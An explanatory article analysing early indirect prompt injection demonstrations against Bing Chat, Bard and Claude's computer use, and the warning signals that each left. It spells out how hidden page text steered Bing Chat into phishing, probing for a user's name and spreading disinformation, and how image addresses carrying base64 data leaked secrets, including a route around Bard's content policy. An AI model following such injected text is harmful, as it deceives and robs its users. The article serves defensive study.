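# Warning signals in the early prompt injection demonstrations against Bing Chat, Bard and Claude's computer use

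## What was demonstrated and what counts as a warning signal

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes words that the model follows as though they were legitimate instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts these words, called the injected text, in a page, document or message. An AI system then reads them and wrongly treats them as instructions from its user. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used injected text against Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard and a version of Anthropic's Claude that operates a computer. They published enough detail for a reader to look for the point in each account at which somebody might have noticed the attack.

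Bing Chat and Bard were assistants, AI systems that mainly answer in text. Claude's computer use was an agent, a system that acts through tools. A tool is any capability beyond writing text, such as searching, reading mail or running a program.

### Why a model can mistake a page for an order

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application joins the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the combined text, as Microsoft explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025). The model then generates a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model receives it in the same text as the user's real order, and the most likely continuation may well be to follow the page's order.

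In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model only predicts the next token, with no internal distinction between "data" and "instructions". He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve the application, and the system follows the line instead of assessing it.

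Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to a flaw in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could interfere with the switch by whistling into the phone. The fix, in the 1980s, was a separate channel for the control signals. Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by submitting the text in a way that the database engine can never interpret as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model has no inherent distinction between data and commands for it to enforce.

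Developers try to separate outside material from instructions by labeling it or by telling the model in advance to ignore any orders it contains. This makes injection harder, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), it is not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) attribute this to models inferring who is speaking more from how the text sounds than from its label.

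People still disagree about whether anyone can build a real boundary. The survey treats it as a research problem with several promising directions, while David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. The dispute makes little difference to the cases of 2023 and 2024, because nobody then had a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions on a page. Protection had to come from limits on what the system could do, or from somebody noticing that something was wrong.

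### Attacking one's own chatbot, and attacking someone else's

The best-known early prompt injection against Bing Chat was direct. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, typed a request that got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Liu was both the user and the attacker, so only Microsoft might have had grounds to complain.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that prompt injection had until then mostly meant people attacking their own chatbots. They showed that an attacker without access to the victim's chatbot can plant text where an AI system is likely to pick it up, such as a website, social media post or email, and wait for someone else's system to read it. Bing Chat was a convenient target because Microsoft had put it in a sidebar of the Edge browser, where it could read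 whatever page was open if the user gave permission. Greshake notes on the accompanying demonstration page that the user only had to chat with Bing while the page containing the planted text was open, without asking about it.

In an indirect injection, the hostile instructions are in content the system reads, whereas a user attacking their own chatbot types them. The hijack takes place in a legitimate session that the real user opened on their own device and account. The usual checks for a hijacked account don't detect it because there is no stolen password or login from an unexpected country. The evidence is in what the system read and what it did afterwards. The user may not be able to see the injected text, since an attacker can make it invisible to human visitors, as Greshake did in the Bing Chat demonstration.

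### The demonstrations, in order

- February to March 2023: Greshake and colleagues publish the paper that introduces indirect prompt injection, along with a web page on which planted text turns Bing Chat into a con artist seeking the user's personal information.
- April 2023: the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports to Microsoft, on 8 April, that text on a page can make Bing Chat leak data through the address of an image. Microsoft notifies him of a fix on 15 June, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the write-up on his blog.
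- September 2023: Rehberger reports a similar leak in Bard to Google on 19 September, soon after Bard gained access to users' documents and email. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* gives 19 October as the date on which Google confirmed a fix.
- October 2024: days after Anthropic releases computer use, Rehberger publishes Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, in which a web page leads the agent to download and run malware.

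All of these demonstrations were researchers' exercises. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) sorts case studies into exercises and incidents. MITRE, an American research non-profit, describes it as a community knowledge base of adversary behaviours. The July 2026 release classes both the Bing Chat demonstration page (AML.CS0020) and the Bard leak (AML.CS0029) as exercises. It keeps "incident" for cases such as AML.CS0053, in which an unknown party distributed an email connector for AI agents that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address.

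ATLAS has no entry for the Bing Chat image leak or for Rehberger's malware run. The entry most like the malware run is AML.CS0055, a May 2025 demonstration from Rehberger's blog in which a web page again led Claude's computer use to download and run a script. AML.CS0046, dated 24 October 2024, is closer in time but less similar. In that case, the security firm HiddenLayer planted text in a PDF file that led the agent to run a command deleting the user's data. MITRE classifies both entries as exercises. There is little doubt that the two missing cases were exercises too, since Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft himself and calls the malware run an "educational demo".

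The dates in MITRE's catalogue need some care as evidence of who could have known what, and when. MITRE dates the Bing Chat case only to 2023 and the Bard case to 23 November, but Willison (2023), in *4th November 2023*, an entry on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, linked to the Bard write-up almost three weeks before that. The blog also gives latest possible publication dates for the Bing Chat page, which Willison (2023) links to in *1st March 2023*, and the malware run, which Willison (2024) links to in *25th October 2024*. The vendors knew about the two image leaks before the public did. Microsoft told Rehberger of a fix 68 days after he reported the first leak. Google confirmed a fix for the other 30 days after his report, but only when he asked, so the fix may have come sooner.

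### What makes something a warning signal

A warning signal is something observable before or during a hijack that is more likely if the system has been hijacked than if it has not. The ratio of these two probabilities, P(S | H) / P(S | not H), measures how strong the signal is, where S is the signal and H is the hijack.

A feature is a strong warning signal if it appears much more often in hijacked sessions than in ordinary ones. To use invented numbers, a feature that appears in 90 of every 100 hijacked sessions and 85 of every 100 ordinary ones is nearly worthless as a signal, despite being common in hijacked sessions. A feature that appears in only 40 of every 100 hijacked sessions but 2 of every 100 ordinary ones is far better, because it is 20 times as common in hijacked sessions. How worried to be after seeing it also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are hijacked.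 The demonstrations don't provide these frequencies, so any judgement about the strength of their signals has to rest on reasoning about how often harmless sessions would look the same.

The words "before or during" also exclude the evidence from the image leaks. The data went where the researcher had arranged to collect it, on his server in the Bing Chat case and in a Google Doc in the Bard case. Its arrival there proved the leak, but the user couldn't see it, and by then the data had already gone.

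There are four places to look for a signal, and an attack tends to pass through them in this order.

The content read is the page, document or message as the system received it, including any parts that a human visitor would not see. Text is suspicious if it is hidden or addresses an AI system instead of a human reader. But ordinary pages also contain many imperative sentences, and an article about prompt injection may well quote an attack in full.

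The system's behaviour can also be a warning signal, including its tone, the questions it asks the user and the subjects it raises. Often the signal is a task mismatch, where the system is doing something other than what the user asked for. Strange behaviour alone is poor evidence of an attack. Greshake and colleagues recall that Bing Chat gave unsettling answers shortly after its launch with no attacker involved, which led Microsoft to limit the length of conversations.

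The outgoing request is anything that goes to another computer, such as a web address the browser fetches or a message the system sends. The relevant details are its destination and its contents. Microsoft lists images, clickable links and tool calls among the ways researchers have extracted data.

The fourth place, the action on the machine, is a download, a command or a change to a file. An assistant that can only write text cannot take these actions, so this place hardly appears in the 2023 cases.

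David C gives developers similar advice. He recommends working out what normal operation looks like and logging enough to spot departures from it, possibly including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its requests to other programs. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests may reveal an early attempt. The model's internal state is arguably a fifth place to look, and Microsoft's researchers have tried to use it for detection. The published accounts of the four demonstrations contain no data on internal state, because the testers were working on other companies' products from the outside.

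### Four questions for every signal

Finding a signal in a record settles rather little. A reader who already knows that the page was malicious will see signs of it everywhere, so each candidate has to face the same questions:

- Who could see it: the user, the vendor that runs the AI system, or the operator of the machine on which an agent works?
- When could they see it?
- What is its innocent look-alike, the ordinary behaviour that produces the same signal?
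- Was a hold still possible?

A hold is a pause before an action takes effect, so that a person or a second check can stop it. Microsoft gives the example of Outlook, where its Copilot assistant can draft an email but the user has to approve the text and send it. The last checkpoint is the latest moment at which a hold would still have prevented the harm. A signal that appears after that point may help with the clean-up, but it comes too late to justify a hold.

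Suppose someone has a page of dishwasher reviews open and asks an assistant which model is quietest. The assistant names one, then adds a warranty registration link that the user didn't ask for.

The user can see the link and knows best what the request was, but probably cannot see the text that the assistant received from the page. The vendor could see both the link and the text, provided that it keeps such records and checks them automatically in time. Because the vendor could see the page's text before the assistant starts to answer, its first chance to notice a warning signal comes before the user's. A machine's operator has no part in this, because nothing has run on the machine.

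Innocent links that look the same are very common. Search assistants routinely cite their sources, as Greshake and colleagues note, and a helpful one might well guess that a person shopping for a dishwasher would like to know about the warranty. The link alone is therefore a weak signal. It would be much stronger if the address belonged to none of the sites the assistant had consulted, or if the linked page prompted for a password.

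A hold is still possible, since a link does nothing until somebody clicks it. The last checkpoint is probably the click, or the moment before the user types in a password if that is what the attacker wants. A sensible hold at that point could be as light as showing the full address and asking whether to continue. Withholding every answer that contains an unrequested link would mostly block useful answers.

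These answers depend heavily on how the address appears. If the assistant had put the same address into an image, the browser would have requested it automatically to display the answer, and the last checkpoint would have passed before the user had anything to click.

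## Signals in the conversation when Bing Chat was steered toward phishing

Before they could try Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues tested indirect injection on their own mock applications, using prepared content instead of the live web. They could only predict that a commercial product would behave the same way. They got access to Bing Chat after releasing the first version of their paper, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. The attacks worked on Bing Chat too. They then informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, according to *Compromising LLMs*, the slides for a 2023 talk by Greshake, Endres and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference.

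### How the text reached the chatbot

The tests used Bing Chat in the Edge sidebar, which could read the open page. Greshake told Vice that Microsoft had not made clear how Bing chose what to read from which tab, but that Bing read some content from the current tab when the sidebar conversation began. Bing could therefore have read the injected text before the user asked a question.

In the paper's tests, Greshake and colleagues put the injected text in HTML comments, notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. On the public demonstration page, Greshake set the text in font size zero. The researchers kept the test files on their own computers so that the files couldn't turn up in other people's searches. They therefore never tested a page that Bing had found through search, though they expected the injection to work there too.

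Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had creative, balanced and precise modes. The attacks often worked in more than one mode. The paper gives example sessions without success rates, but reports that the injected text often worked on the first attempt.

### From the weather to a link

The paper's fullest record of a conversation comes from the test that drew out a user's real name. The researchers imagined a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers by planting text on a page they are likely to visit. A member of the research team played the user.

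The user began by asking about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had any plans for that day. The question was small talk that followed naturally from the weather.

The user replied that there was only work. Bing Chat asked what kind of work it was and whether the user enjoyed it. By now the weather had dropped out of the conversation, and the questions were about the user instead of anything the user wanted to know. This was a task mismatch, although a mild one.

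When the user said they were a journalist, Bing Chat asked what topics they covered and whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. The question about their name was the clearest warning sign before the link appeared, because nothing the user had asked for depended on the answer. But a user who was enjoying the chat might well have taken it for curiosity.

The user later shared an article and the name John Smith. Bing Chat thanked the user for their trust and announced a "special surprise", a website about the protopia movement. It said that only people with a special code could enter, and that it had made one from the user's name. The link ended with this code, which was the name written backwards with two letters swapped. A user who looked closely at the address might have recognised their name.

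The user then asked what the link was. Bing Chat described a secret online community that could help the user's career, and assured them they wouldn't regret clicking. A real user who asked this question would already have been suspicious, but within the conversation they could only ask the hijacked chatbot.

The injected text in this session contained a goal and an instruction to be discreet. It didn't specify topics or persuasion techniques, so Bing Chat built its approach from what the user had told it. A filter for known scam phrases would probably have found very little in this conversation.

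### Gift cards and browser updates

In the phishing test, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a free Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. It added, "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time." The link's harmless wording hid an address where a real attacker could put a fake sign-in page. The model came up with the urgency itself, as Greshake and colleagues had not told it how to convince the user.

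In their malware tests, the researchers instructed Bing Chat only to get the user to follow a link. Bing Chat presented the link as an urgent security update containing the latest version of Edge, with patches that would protect the user from hackers. The researchers recognised the sense of danger, the claim of authority and the offer of help as standard methods of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. Vice describes another example, in which Bing Chat said it needed the user's credit card details to place an order for them.

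All of these tests showed the user a persuasive message, but the last point at which the user could stop the attack varied. In the gift-card test, an attacker would get the password only when the user typed it into the imitation page. In the malware test, opening the page might have been enough, because some malicious pages start a download as soon as they are visited. In the name test, typing the name into the chat gave it to Microsoft, but the attacker would get it only when the user clicked the link, whereas data sent through an image needs no click.

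### Who could have noticed, and when

| Signal | Who could see it | When it appeared | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the page | Microsoft; a user only by inspecting the page's code | Before the first answer | Before the model read the page, to prevent the steering itself |
| Unasked personal questions | The user and Microsoft | Right after the weather answer | The click that would send the name |
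| Urgency | The user and Microsoft | In the message that offered the link | The click, or typing the password |
| Unrequested link with a disguised address | Microsoft before display; the user afterwards, by checking the address | Late in the name test, at once in a blunter attack | The click, or typing the password |
| Steering across several turns | Microsoft in the log; the user by thinking back | From about the second unasked question | The click, or typing the password |

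The earliest signal was hidden text, which the user had almost no chance of seeing. Ordinary pages also contain hidden text, such as programmers' comments, collapsed menus and labels for screen readers. But few legitimate pages would contain hidden text that addresses an AI system and gives it a purpose to keep from the user, and an article about prompt injection would normally display its examples to readers. Search engines had long penalised pages that used hidden text to improve their ranking, so checking for it wasn't a new idea. However, an attacker doesn't have to hide the text. Greshake pointed out to Vice that it could be in a comment on somebody else's website.

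The personal questions are harder to judge. In preview notes from early 2023, Microsoft announced that it had loosened Bing's manner and that its responses "should be more engaging". A chatbot tuned this way might well ask about someone's plans, so the first question is a very weak signal. The question about a pen name is much better evidence, especially because each question asked for something more identifying than the last. A person reading the whole log would probably notice this pattern quickly, but a filter that examined one message at a time would miss it.

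Pressure that comes with a link and a request for a password has far fewer innocent explanations than pressure alone. Urgency has many honest uses, in advertising and in real security notices. Pressure from Bing Chat could also have been part of the chatbot's own bad behaviour after its launch, when it was "gaslighting and defaming people", as Willison recalls in *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). Anyone who saw it push a user in early March could reasonably have blamed the product.

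Link text that differs from the address is a weak signal by itself, because almost every link on the web has it. It becomes a strong signal when the text names one company and the address belongs to another, as when a link for an Amazon gift card leads to a site other than Amazon's. Software can check for this mismatch before the user sees the answer. The check would have found nothing in the name test, because the secret community had no known website to compare with the address.

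The steering usually lasted for the whole session. If the user didn't give a name when first asked, Bing Chat could ask again later. A chatbot is supposed to remember the conversation, but returning to a personal question that the user has passed over is odd. Microsoft's limit on conversation length, which was six turns at one point, probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because in the published account the link appears after about four messages from the user. Greshake also told Vice that the injection stayed active until the user had both cleared the conversation and closed the page, so starting a new conversation with the same tab open could have restarted the steering.

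### The filters watched the wrong text

By the time Greshake and colleagues wrote up their tests, Bing Chat already ended the conversation when a user typed a known attack prompt. The same kind of prompt still worked when it came from a web page. They concluded that Bing Chat seemed to filter what the user typed and what the model wrote, but not the outside material the model read.

Microsoft's own account of the product's safeguards, *The new Bing* (April 2023), is consistent with this. It lists search queries, chat prompts and generated responses as the text that classifiers check for harmful content. It also mentions filters on search results, so Microsoft checked some web content, but it doesn't mention the text of a page open in the sidebar. The updated version from February 2024, when the product had become Copilot in Bing, has the same list. A public summary may leave things out, and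 the researchers' tests are better evidence of what the filters missed.

The mismatch makes sense if Microsoft was mainly thinking of users who attack the chatbot themselves, because ending the session then stops the attacker. In the name test, a filter aimed at such users would have found nothing suspicious in a question about the weather.

The filter on answers had another gap. If the model began to write something plainly forbidden, such as a reply to a question about making a bomb, Bing Chat deleted the answer midway. But the deletion didn't remove the injected text, and the model was still playing the role that text had given it when the user asked a follow-up question.

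A deleted answer was therefore a warning signal from Microsoft's own system. But deletions presumably also happened all the time because curious or mischievous users asked for something forbidden, so ending every such session would have been heavy-handed. Scanning the open page after a deletion would have been milder, and would have checked the text that nobody was filtering.

This would have done little about the phishing, though, because the gift-card and browser-update messages reached the user in full. Microsoft's examples of what the classifiers were meant to catch include self-harm, violence, hateful speech and text that could relate to illegal activities. The last of these might cover fraud, but a cheerful message about a prize doesn't look much like any of them.

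### The link that looked like further reading

The attempt that was hardest for an observer to spot put no pressure on the user. Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat add a malicious link to its ordinary answers as a suggestion for more information. In their published example, the first two links are legitimate search results and the third is the attacker's.

Normal answers looked like this by design. Microsoft explains that answers relying on web search came with references and a "Learn more" section linking to the results behind them. It advised users to check these sources because the chatbot could make mistakes, so users who followed the advice might have been more likely to click the phishing link than those who didn't.

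None of the signals from the other tests would have helped. Bing Chat didn't ask for personal information, it stayed on the subject, and the wording of the link suited the topic. Many normal answers include a further-reading link, so seeing one is almost no evidence that somebody has hijacked the session. The user could inspect the address, but usually wouldn't know which address to expect.

Microsoft was better placed to detect the attacker's link because its system had supplied the search results to the model. Before displaying an answer, the system could have compared each link in it with the addresses of those results, and the attacker's link would not have matched. Checking only whether the address appeared in the text the model had read would not have been enough, because the injected text contained it.

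The comparison would also have flagged some harmless links. A page open in the sidebar may contain useful links, and a user who asks for a summary may want them. Adverts also add links that nobody requested. The paper notes that Microsoft was exploring adverts in the chat, and that users might struggle to tell which parts of an answer were advertising.

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in September that the security firm Malwarebytes had found adverts in Bing Chat that led to sites with malware. A search for a legitimate Australian business brought up two malicious adverts, one aimed at network administrators and the other at lawyers. The attackers had apparently bought advertising space, perhaps through Bing's ordinary search results, so they did not need to inject anything.

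A harmful link in a Bing Chat answer does not prove that the model was hijacked. Before blaming an injection, anyone reconstructing the session would have to find injected text in what the model had read. The cause matters less when deciding whether to place a hold, since showing the full address first protects the user in either case.

### What a supervising model could catch

Greshake and colleagues considered adding a second language model to look for attacks on the first without reading the retrieved page, so that the injected text couldn't steer both. They thought this might catch attacks whose purpose doesn't depend on the sources, such as some scams. The supervisor might well catch the attack in the weather session, because the question about a pen name is strange even to a reader who hasn't seen the web page. It would be less useful against the further-reading link, because it can't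 tell which of the three links doesn't belong without seeing the sources.

The researchers expected a supervisor to fail to catch disinformation and other manipulated answers, several of which they had produced on Bing Chat. In one test it denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In others it summarized search results incorrectly, slanted its political answers to suit the type of person described to it, or promoted something without disclosing that it was advertising.

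To catch a distorted summary, the supervisor has to compare it with the source, which means reading the injected text and possibly following it. A simpler model that hasn't learned to follow instructions would be safer, but the researchers feared that it might miss disguised instructions. They had already made one disguised injection work on Bing Chat.

Two of these tests left signs that a user could notice. In one, the injected text told Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times*. When the user asked for US news headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary above them. The user could see both, although few people would compare them. Bing Chat later claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility and, in one session, cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's "verified" badge. Anyone who opened the article would have seen that it wasn't about the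 newspaper's credibility.

The other clue comes from the Einstein test, in which Bing Chat summarised one of the articles wrongly during the attack but correctly in a session without injected text. Microsoft could in principle have answered some questions twice, with and without the open page, and compared the results. That would double the work, and it wouldn't help when the user's question is about the page itself. A language model's two answers may also differ even without an attack.

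In a final group of tests, the injected text made Bing Chat less useful or stopped it from working. It timed out, returned links with no text, or searched for a corrupted version of the user's question and sometimes invented an answer. Users would notice some of these problems, but they look much like ordinary faults.

Distorted summaries remained a problem after Bing Chat. According to Wikipedia, *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that invisible text on a page could make ChatGPT's search tool give a positive assessment despite negative reviews.

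### Microsoft's response

Microsoft told Vice it was aware of the report and was "taking appropriate action to help protect customers". It said the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge", and advised people to be careful about sharing sensitive personal information. This advice is reasonable for the gift-card test, where the password is the last thing the user hands over. It is less useful for the name test, because a full name hardly feels sensitive in a friendly conversation.

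The point about the preview version soon stopped mattering. In mid-March 2023, Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* announced that sidebar chat, previously limited to Edge Dev, was coming to newer versions of the regular browser for people with Bing preview access. The same update raised the conversation limit from 10 turns to 15. The attacks still worked after this. Twitter removed the newspaper's badge in early April, so the session in which Bing Chat cited that article must have taken place later.

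Greshake notes on the demonstration page that Microsoft was also preventing Bing Chat from reading pages hosted on GitHub Pages, a free web-hosting service. The demonstration page was hosted there, so the block was probably a reaction to it, though Greshake doesn't give Microsoft's reason. Unlike a classifier, a block like this works however the injected text is phrased, but it covered only one host and shut out the many harmless pages there.

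By April 2023 the danger was well known outside the security field. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), computer scientist Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich predicted "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. The following March, Fortune (2024) reported on new Microsoft safety features for developers who build assistants with Azure AI Studio, including "prompt shields" to detect and block attacks. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Solution For Chatbot Trickery*, the prompt shields extended Microsoft's earlier protection against direct attacks to cover indirect ones.

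In its 2025 account, which cites the Greshake paper, Microsoft says it uses the shields to scan external content and blocks certain untrusted links, but that reliable detection is still an open research problem. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects the user's security, for example by leaking data or causing an action the user didn't intend. The name test seems to qualify, since a click would send the name to the attacker, but a summary that leaves out a newspaper might not.

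## Signals in the web addresses when Bing Chat and Bard leaked data

In Rehberger's two demonstrations, Bing Chat and Bard sent out data while the user only read the answer, whereas the phishing tests needed the user's help. Both leaks worked through images, and most of the evidence was in the images' web addresses.

### Why showing an image sends a request

A chatbot's model produces only text. To include a picture in an answer, it writes the picture's web address in a notation called Markdown. The chat page turns this into HTML, the code that browsers display, and the browser fetches the picture from the address.

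Browsers load the pictures on a web page without asking the user, because approving each one would be tedious. The page's code contains only a picture's address, so the browser has to request the picture from the computer at that address, which may belong to somebody other than the page's owner. Browsers limit what a script from one site can read on another, but those limits don't stop a page from loading pictures from other sites.

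An address can also carry data. For example, the address of a map on a weather site might end in "?city=Leeds", which the site's server uses to choose the map. Servers commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so the site's owner can later see that someone requested a map of Leeds. If the address ended in a password instead, the log would contain the password. The data arrives with the request, so this happens even if the server doesn't send back a picture.

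Newsletter senders have long tracked who opens their emails by including a tiny image with a different address for each recipient. A request for that image shows that the recipient has opened the message. The sender writes each address before sending the email, so it can contain only what the sender already knows. A hijacked chatbot, however, writes the address during the conversation and can include anything the user has typed or the chatbot has read.

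### A secret on the page that Bing Chat was reading

Embrace The Red describes a test in which a user opened a web page and started chatting with Bing Chat. The page contained injected text of a kind that anyone could leave in a comment or advert. The secret that the test was meant to steal was further down the same page.

The injected text took over Bing Chat immediately, but no data left for another two turns. Bing Chat then added an image to its answer. The image's address was on Rehberger's own domain and contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, together with the secret, all encoded in base64. Base64 is a standard way of writing data with only letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded text is unreadable at a glance, but anyone can decode it because base64 uses no key. Rehberger's server received the encoded data.

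He concluded that a comment or an advert was enough to steal anything else on the same page. This would hardly matter on a public news article, because the attacker could read it anyway. It would matter on a page that shows different content to each visitor, such as an account page with an order history, if strangers can also put text on it.

### The opening words of a conversation with Bard

On 19 September 2023, Google connected Bard to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive through a feature called Extensions. Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, suggested having Bard find dates for a group trip in old emails, or summarise a CV stored in Drive. Rehberger, who had worked on the leak with Kai Greshake and another security researcher, Joseph Thacker, reported it to Google the same day. Singh, in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, writes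 that the three needed less than 24 hours after Extensions launched. Willison called the leak the first reported prompt injection attack on Bard's access to personal documents.

In the demonstration, the user first chatted with Bard and gave it some text, then brought in a shared Google Doc that contained the injected text. Bard's answer included an image whose address contained the first 20 words of the conversation. Those words came before the document, so being careful after opening it would not have protected them. Twenty words isn't much, but people often open a conversation by explaining what they want and why.

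Embrace The Red points out that an attacker can share a Google Doc with people who never asked for it. The injected text can then take effect when a victim's search through Bard brings up the document, even if the victim wasn't looking for it.

Bard had a content security policy, which Bing Chat apparently lacked in April. Such a policy tells the browser which domains a website may load images and other content from. Bard's policy blocked Rehberger's first attempt, which used an image on an outside server. The version that worked sent the data to a Google domain that the policy allowed.

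David C advises watching for failed attempts, and Rehberger needed ten tries to get the injected text right. A website can have browsers report the requests that its policy blocks, so if Google collected such reports for Bard, it may have had a record of the blocked image before Rehberger wrote in. But the whole development took less than a day, and an attacker would probably practise on their own account, as a researcher does. The victim's session would then contain only the version that worked.

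### The picture came too late to warn anyone

The user's main clue was the image itself. A user who hadn't asked for a picture might have wondered why one appeared, which was a kind of task mismatch. Rehberger also had both chatbots print a message that the injection had succeeded, but a real attacker would leave that out.

It was a weak signal, though, because both products also showed pictures in normal use. Bing Chat could create images on request, and Pinsky lists pictures from Google Search among the features that Bard's English-language users already had. If the picture failed to load, it would look like an ordinary fault to the user.

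The timing of the signal was a bigger problem than its weakness. The browser sent the request before there was anything to see, so even a very suspicious user could only discover the leak afterwards. The last chance to stop the request was just before the chat page displayed the answer, and only the vendor's software could act then.

A hold would therefore have had to be automatic, at least at first. For example, the chat page could have shown an empty frame and loaded the picture only if the user asked for it, as some email programs do with tracking images. But a user who clicked on the frame out of curiosity would still have sent the data. So the frame would have needed to show where the request was going and, ideally, what was in it, though few users could have made sense of a long string of base64.

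### An unfamiliar destination

Software can easily check an image's domain. In the Bing Chat test, the domain belonged to Rehberger and was unrelated to Microsoft.

Web pages load images from other companies' domains all the time, so an outside image address is almost meaningless as a warning sign on the open web. It is much more informative in a chatbot, because the vendor knows where its own images come from. Neither Microsoft nor Google has published figures on how often harmless answers included outside images. They were probably rare or unimportant in Bing Chat, since Microsoft later managed without them.

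An employer that monitors its network might also have noticed a browser contacting a strange domain. But encryption would normally hide the rest of the address, and the data would already have been sent.

This signal was missing in Bard's case because requests from a Google product to a Google domain are routine. Someone reviewing a log of destinations afterward would probably have skipped over it.

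### Words from the conversation in the address

The contents of the address were much better evidence, because the address of a harmless image rarely needs to include the first 20 words of a private conversation. In Bard's case the words were readable, so a program with access to the conversation could have found them by simply comparing the address with the conversation.

Some harmless addresses contain the user's words. A link to a page of search results usually includes the search, and a map of Leeds may well have "Leeds" in its address because the user typed it. A single shared word is therefore no sign of a leak, but the signal gets stronger as the match gets longer, and 20 words in a row are very hard to explain innocently.

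Bing Chat's address is harder to judge by eye. Base64 turns every three characters of plain English text into four, so a 200-character summary becomes 268 characters. The address would have looked long and meaningless, as many harmless ones do. Links in newsletters and adverts often end in codes that identify the reader or the campaign. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search services download web pages, used such links to test whether a page personalised for one account could reach another account, and found no leak. OpenAI's and xAI's services kept every code in the address when they fetched the page. Anthropic's service first removed three common tracking codes but kept two other items that can distinguish readers.

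A filter that blocked every address containing an unreadable code would block many harmless requests. A better filter would decode what it could and compare the result with the session. In the Bing Chat test, the decoded text would have contained the secret exactly as it appeared on the page. The summary would have been harder to match because the model had written it in its own words.

Microsoft and Google, unlike users, could have done any of this in time, because their systems had the conversation, the page or document, and the finished answer before the browser requested anything.

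### The two quiet turns before the leak

Rehberger delayed the Bing Chat leak to show that the attacker stays in control of the conversation after the first answer. The delay was a weak warning signal because it consisted of ordinary conversation, but it made the cause harder to find. A user puzzled by the picture would naturally think about the question they had just asked, not the page they had opened a few minutes earlier. Anyone reconstructing such a session has to go back to when the model first read outside material, because the last thing it read may not be responsible.

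The delay also gave Microsoft more time to scan the page. The injected text had reached the model by the first answer and the data left two turns later, so even a slow scan, running while the user kept chatting, could have finished before the leak. Bard's image appeared as soon as the document entered the conversation, so a scan would have had to finish before Bard's answer was displayed, or else hold the answer back.

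### How Microsoft and Google closed the leaks

On 15 June 2023, Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the leak he had reported on 8 April. He repeated his tests, and they no longer worked. Embrace The Red attributes this at least partly to a new content security policy, which let the browser load images from only four Bing domains and still allowed the pictures that Bing Chat created for users. Rehberger added that Microsoft might have made other changes that he couldn't see. Bing Chat also seemed to have put his domain on a block list, which would not have stopped an attacker with a different domain.

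Rehberger's 2026 post on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, gives a different date for Microsoft's fix, May 2023. His 2023 post is the better source because he wrote it much closer to the events and it gives exact days. Microsoft may have put the policy in place in May and told him only in June, but he doesn't say so.

In its 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft credits Rehberger with the discovery and describes its response as deterministic, meaning that it works every time instead of only making an attack less likely. A content security policy is deterministic because the browser enforces it, and text on a web page cannot override it. Injected text could still hijack Bing Chat and change what it told the user, including which links it offered.

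Google confirmed on 19 October 2023 that it had fixed the Bard leak, but did not say how. Embrace The Red notes that the content security policy had not changed and that Bard still displayed images. Rehberger guessed that Google had started to filter data out of image addresses. Willison wanted to know how well the fix would work against variations of the attack, but nobody outside Google could easily judge that.

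Google later gave more detail about the defenses in Gemini, the assistant that replaced Bard. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini does not display images from external addresses, and it replaces suspicious-looking links with a note that it has removed them. This describes Gemini in 2025, so it does not show how Google fixed Bard in 2023.

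*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products in which Rehberger had found and reported the same weakness. Five are Google's, including Bard, three are Microsoft's, and the others are ChatGPT, Claude and Discord. By the time Google launched Extensions, Microsoft had known about the problem for five months and had fixed it in Bing Chat. Google evidently also knew that outside images were a risk, since Bard already had a policy restricting them, but that policy was too permissive toward Google's own domains.

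### Running both addresses through three checks

Just before displaying an answer, a chat service could check whether each image address has a trusted domain, whether it contains data from the session, and whether that exact address was already public. The table shows the results these checks would have given for the two leaks, using the list of domains that Microsoft adopted after the Bing Chat leak and the policy that Bard had at the time.

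| Check | Bing Chat's image | Bard's image | Harmless images it might also flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the domain trusted? | Flagged | Not flagged | Pictures from any site missing from the list |
| Does the address contain session data? | Flagged, if the check decodes base64 | Flagged | A map or chart based on what the user typed |
| Was this exact address already public? | Flagged | Flagged | A picture that the chatbot has just made for the user |

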